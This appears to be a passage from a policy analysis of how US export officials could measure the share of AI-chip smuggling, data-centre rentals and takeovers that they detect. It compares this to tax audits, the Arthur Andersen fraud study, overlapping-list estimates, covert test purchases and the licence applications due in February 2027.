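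Hidden owners and resellers pose a similar problem for chip controls. An inspector who reads Douro's customer list but not its reseller's is like a tax examiner who checks the owner's return but not the business's accounts. Comparing several inspectors' findings would not reveal what they missed if none of them looked at the reseller's records.

### Random audits of chip buyers

BIS could audit a random sample of chip buyers and count how many of the evaders it finds were already known to the agency. Private auditors could do some of the audits, though Avellar and Grunewald note that no system for accrediting them exists yet.

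The main difficulty is that evaders may be rare. If 2 per cent of buyers divert chips, 500 perfect audits would find about ten diverters. Suppose BIS already knew about two of the ten. The measured detection rate would be 20 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 56 per cent, about as wide as the range Epoch AI assumed. Even 500 audits would be half the number of end-use checks that BIS made in 2021 across all controlled products.

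A random sample could also miss the buyers that matter most. The IRS warns that a small sample may include none of the few very large evaders. In Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, two companies account for 89 per cent of the computing power. If BIS chose 500 of 20,000 buyers at random, each would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of selection. BIS would do better to audit all of the largest buyers and a random sample of the rest.

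The audits would have to be much more thorough than ordinary checks. In 2004 GAO found that US officials who visited foreign buyers after shipment frequently did not check whether the buyers were obeying their licence conditions, and often lacked the technical training to judge. BIS would find little evasion through random visits of that kind, and might conclude that little was taking place.

Unlike the IRS, BIS could give the same KYC file to several analysts without contacting the customer again, and so compare their performance directly. If one analyst found restricted owners behind 12 of 100 customers and another found only six, the second missed at least half, assuming the first was right. Neither analyst would find an owner who doesn't appear in the records available to them.

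### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

A sudden increase in scrutiny can also reveal how much was missed before. The fraud at Enron destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had been one of the five biggest American audit firms. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched those companies for another scandal. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this extra scrutiny to estimate what share of corporate fraud comes to light in normal times.

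They compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited with 2,404 that it had not. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so companies could not have changed their behaviour in anticipation of the scrutiny. If misconduct had been equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, then:

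normal detection rate = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed

One of their measures was restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. Their results imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 per cent) and 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9 per cent) restated their accounts. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 34 per cent. For fraud exposed by auditors, the rate was 29 per cent, but it was based on only 21 cases, apparently seven at former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere. One fewer case at the former Andersen clients would have raised the rate to 34 per cent.

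Dyck and colleagues combine these two measures to estimate that one-third of corporate fraud is detected, with a 95 per cent interval of 24 to 45 per cent. Two broader measures gave 47 and 52 per cent. The one-third figure mostly reflects restatements, which greatly outnumber the other cases. Restatements due to clerical errors were left out, but the remaining ones are not proof of fraud.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for the years before the collapse and found no sign that they were. They also compared misconduct that came to light from 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference. The estimate also assumes that scrutiny exposed all the misconduct at Andersen's former clients, which is harder to defend.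 If it exposed only 80 per cent, the normal detection rate would be about 27 per cent instead of 33, so the researchers treat their estimate as an upper limit.

A similar experiment with chips would need an increase in scrutiny unrelated to how likely the buyers were to cheat. The Super Micro indictment presumably led to closer checks on the company's other customers, but dishonest buyers may have preferred a supplier whose executives could allegedly get holds lifted. The November 2026 rule brings new scrutiny to buyers in Malaysia and four other countries. But National Law Review (2026) notes that the US government considers the risk of diversion elevated in those countries, so extra discoveries there might only mean that more diversion was taking place.

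BIS could avoid this problem by investigating companies chosen at random. Suppose it investigated 200 importers intensively and found past diversion at eight of them, or 4 per cent, while ordinary enforcement had found it at 20 of 2,000 similar importers, or 1 per cent. Ordinary enforcement's detection rate would then be about 25 per cent, or lower if the intensive investigations also missed some diversion.

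### Are these the studies behind Epoch AI's figures?

Epoch AI gives detection rates of 33 per cent for corporate fraud and 25 per cent for tax evasion in a footnote that cites no study, so the origin of the figures cannot be established. The first matches the result Dyck and colleagues published in 2023. The second could come from an IRS statement that estimates including undetected income are two to four times as large as those based only on what examiners found. That implies examiners detect 25 to 50 per cent of the total.

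The detection rate would depend on the study chosen. A draft of the corporate-fraud paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put the detected share at one quarter, which rose to one third in the published version. For taxes, 25 per cent is at the bottom of the IRS's range, while Feinstein's results and the figures in GAO's report both point to about 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, Epoch AI's estimate from known diversions would fall from 530,000 H100-equivalents to about 265,000.

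The tax figures also give only the share of evasion that an examiner finds on audited returns, and most returns are never audited. To use invented numbers, if the IRS audited one return in 100 at random and found half the evasion on each, it would detect only 0.5 per cent of all evasion. Epoch AI's estimate of undetected chip smuggling has to include the smugglers nobody investigated.

The corporate-fraud rate is closer to what is needed, because it covers companies under normal scrutiny, whether or not anyone had singled them out. But it comes from companies with over $750 million in assets, which have outside auditors and shareholders' lawyers who can profit from exposing fraud. A new front company in Malaysia has few outsiders checking it this way. Dyck and colleagues found that the detection rate for securities fraud, one broad measure, was 47 per cent at large companies and 29 per cent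 at smaller ones. This suggests that the rate for front companies could be lower still, though Epoch AI may be right that catching a smuggler exposes earlier shipments. The study also measures detection by number of companies, while Epoch AI applies its rate to computing power.

### Estimates from overlapping lists

If two groups look for the same cases independently, the overlap between their lists indicates how many cases both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

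Suppose prosecutors know of 12 smuggling cases and journalists know of 10, with four on both lists. Prosecutors have found four of the journalists' 10 cases, or 40 per cent. If those 10 are typical of all cases, then the prosecutors' 12 cases are 40 per cent of the total:

total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together the two groups know of 18 different cases (12 + 10 − 4), so the estimate implies that 12 more are undiscovered.

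The estimate comes out too low when one list feeds the other. Suppose there really are 30 cases, and the journalists write about four more after reading the indictments. Their list grows to 14 and the overlap to eight, but nobody has discovered anything new. The calculation now gives:

total = 12 × 14 ÷ 8 = 21

The prosecutors' apparent detection rate has risen from 40 to 57 per cent (12 ÷ 21) because journalists read court documents. The same error occurs if officials leak cases to reporters or open investigations after reading the news. If journalists avoid stories that prosecutors have already made public, the overlap shrinks and the estimate of the total number of cases is too high.

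Differences in how easy schemes are to find also push the estimate down, even if prosecutors and journalists never communicate. For example, if 20 conspicuous schemes each had a 50 per cent chance of appearing on each list, and another 40 were so well hidden that neither group could find them, each list would contain about 10 schemes, with about five on both. The estimated total would be about 20 (10 × 10 ÷ 5), although the true total is 60.

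It can be hard to tell whether two reports of chip smuggling describe the same case. The Super Micro indictment did not name the buyer, and Epoch AI could say only that Company-1 and Megaspeed "appear to be different companies". In the example above, one wrong match would raise the overlap from four to five and lower the estimated total from 30 to 24, while one missed match would reduce the overlap to three and raise the estimate to 40. The chips in the Financial Times's 2025 report are just as hard to match to a case, because the newspaper mentioned Dell and Asus servers as well as Super Micro's, and several smugglers could have supplied them.

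Researchers could estimate some of the dependence between the two lists by adding a third, perhaps of importers identified from customs data. The third list would provide no information about schemes that all three groups are bound to miss. The lists would also have to come from separate sources. All Eyes on Wagner and C4ADS both identified Elb International, for example, but both used trade data, so their agreement is weak evidence that few other importers remain undiscovered.

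Even a good estimate of the number of cases would not give the number of chips. Epoch AI's cases range from six chips to about 80,000, so 12 undiscovered cases could involve almost any number of chips. Its database also excludes attempts known to have failed. This is sensible for estimating how many chips reached China, but it would understate how often the authorities find attempts.

### Covert purchases and planted cases

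Officials can also create test cases themselves, so they know exactly how many there are to find. GAO's *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (2009) describes such a test of export controls. GAO set up a fictitious company, run by a fictitious person, to acquire 12 controlled items, according to a congressional hearing statement in Vote Smart's *Commercial Sales of Military Technologies* (2009). Ensign's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls* reports that the investigators bought goods including accelerometers for "smart" bombs and gyro chips for guiding missiles. They then exported items undetected to a country known as a transit point for terrorists and foreign governments seeking such technology. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Says U.S. Export Control System Needs "Fundamental Reexamination"* says the exports were dummy versions.

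The test shows that somebody could get controlled technology out of the United States in 2009, but it is a poor basis for a detection rate. The purchases were legal, because domestic sales needed no export licence, so the sellers had not necessarily failed to do anything required of them. The number of exports was also small. Even if investigators sent 12 parcels and all of them got through, the true chance of detection could be as high as 22 per cent, because at that rate 12 parcels in a row would still get through about once in 20 attempts (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). A gyro chip is also far easier to overlook than a pallet of servers. Gregory Kutz, the GAO official who presented the results, concluded that the best chance of stopping such exports was at the point of sale, which fits the Super Micro case, where the company's own staff had the earliest known doubts.

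BIS could run a larger test of sellers of AI chips. Officials posing as a company with a concealed Chinese parent might approach 50 sellers and withdraw before paying. If 15 sellers refused the order or reported it, the measured detection rate would be 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 18 to 45 per cent. The result would apply only to buyers about as convincing as the officials. A real smuggler with years of accounts and a working data centre might be detected much less often.

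Smugglers' orders occasionally provide an unplanned test of detection. Epoch AI quotes a news report about a broker called William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the 2,400 chips as diverted. The visitors wanted to check that the costly equipment was properly installed, so they may not have been looking for a restricted user.

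Planted cases can test the analysts who review records. BIS might mix 20 invented customer files, each with a restricted owner behind several holding companies, into 500 real files awaiting review. If the analysts flagged 12 of the 20, they would have caught 60 per cent of the planted cases. The chance of discovery in practice would be lower, because analysts do not review every company in time.

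The same approach could test location checks. With BIS's agreement, an operator could move a few chips to another permitted site without telling the people who monitor them. But the designers of any such test would probably copy methods from past cases. Investigators have learned to recognise those methods, so the measured detection rate would be higher than the true rate for evaders who use new ones.

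### Measuring takeovers and rentals

The models of chip smuggling described earlier do not give a detection rate for takeovers or rentals. ChinaTalk's multiplier for unreported rentals comes closest, but it was an assumption. It was also based on what the public knew, which may be very different from what BIS knew.

To measure a detection rate, researchers would first need to define precisely which cases count. They might count every rental outside the United States that gives restricted companies more than 12 million TPP, whether or not it was lawful when it began. They would then need a list of the data centres large enough to offer that much, a reliable way to find out who used a sample of them, and a dated record of what BIS knew beforehand. The detection rate would be the share of such rentals found in the sample that BIS already knew about.

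Finding the true users would be the hardest part. Auditors would have to follow each reseller's contracts to the final user and find out who owned that user. If they stopped at the reseller, they would repeat the mistake of the tax audits that did not look inside private businesses. Resellers in other countries might refuse to cooperate, and leaving them out would exclude the rentals that BIS was least likely to have found.

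Takeovers of companies that hold large numbers of chips are probably too rare for a random sample to be useful, but they may be few enough to list in full. Researchers could compile every change of control among data-centre companies over, say, five years, investigate the buyers and their lenders, and check whether BIS had known of each restricted buyer before the deal closed. Three or four deals with restricted buyers would be too few to give a meaningful percentage, but they would show what evidence was available before closing. The list would miss any loan that gave someone control without changing shareholdings.

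### The licence applications due by February 2027

BIS may soon be able to partly test how well it detects rentals. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on a large scale need a licence under section 744.24 by 17 February 2027 to continue, so applications should reach BIS well before then. BIS could then check which of the applicants' arrangements it knew about before it published the rule. It does not normally publish licence applications, so outsiders would need it to release the totals.

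Suppose BIS has a list of 20 known arrangements and then receives 50 applications, 15 of them from data centres on the list. It would already have known of 30 per cent of the applicants (15 ÷ 50). The calculation for overlapping lists would give an estimate of about 67 arrangements in total (20 × 50 ÷ 15).

Both results would probably be too favourable to BIS. An operator that suspects BIS already knows about its customers has more reason to apply than one that expects to stay hidden. In the example, 75 per cent of the known operators came forward. If only 25 per cent of the unknown ones did, the 35 unexpected applications would represent 140 arrangements. The total would be 160, and BIS would have known of 12.5 per cent of them.

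BIS could not tell from the applications alone which of these figures was right. Some operators might stop serving restricted customers, or reduce the service below the threshold, and so not need to apply. Others might worry that applying would be an admission of past violations, since BIS claims that some past rentals already needed a licence. Operators that deal through resellers might not know that they have a restricted customer. To find out how many operators needed a licence but did not apply, BIS would have to audit a random sample of the data centres that did not apply.

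The applications could still provide the first real data on how long rentals go unnoticed. Suppose the 50 rentals had run for a combined 600 months, counting each one until BIS discovered it or, if it never did, until the rule was published. Fifteen discoveries in 600 months would be a rate of 2.5 per cent a month, which gives a 46 per cent chance of discovery within two years (1 − 0.975²⁴). This rate would apply to rentals whose operators later came forward, at a time when most lawyers thought the arrangements were legal and the parties had little reason to conceal them. From February, anyone who continues without a licence will have a much stronger reason to conceal the rental.
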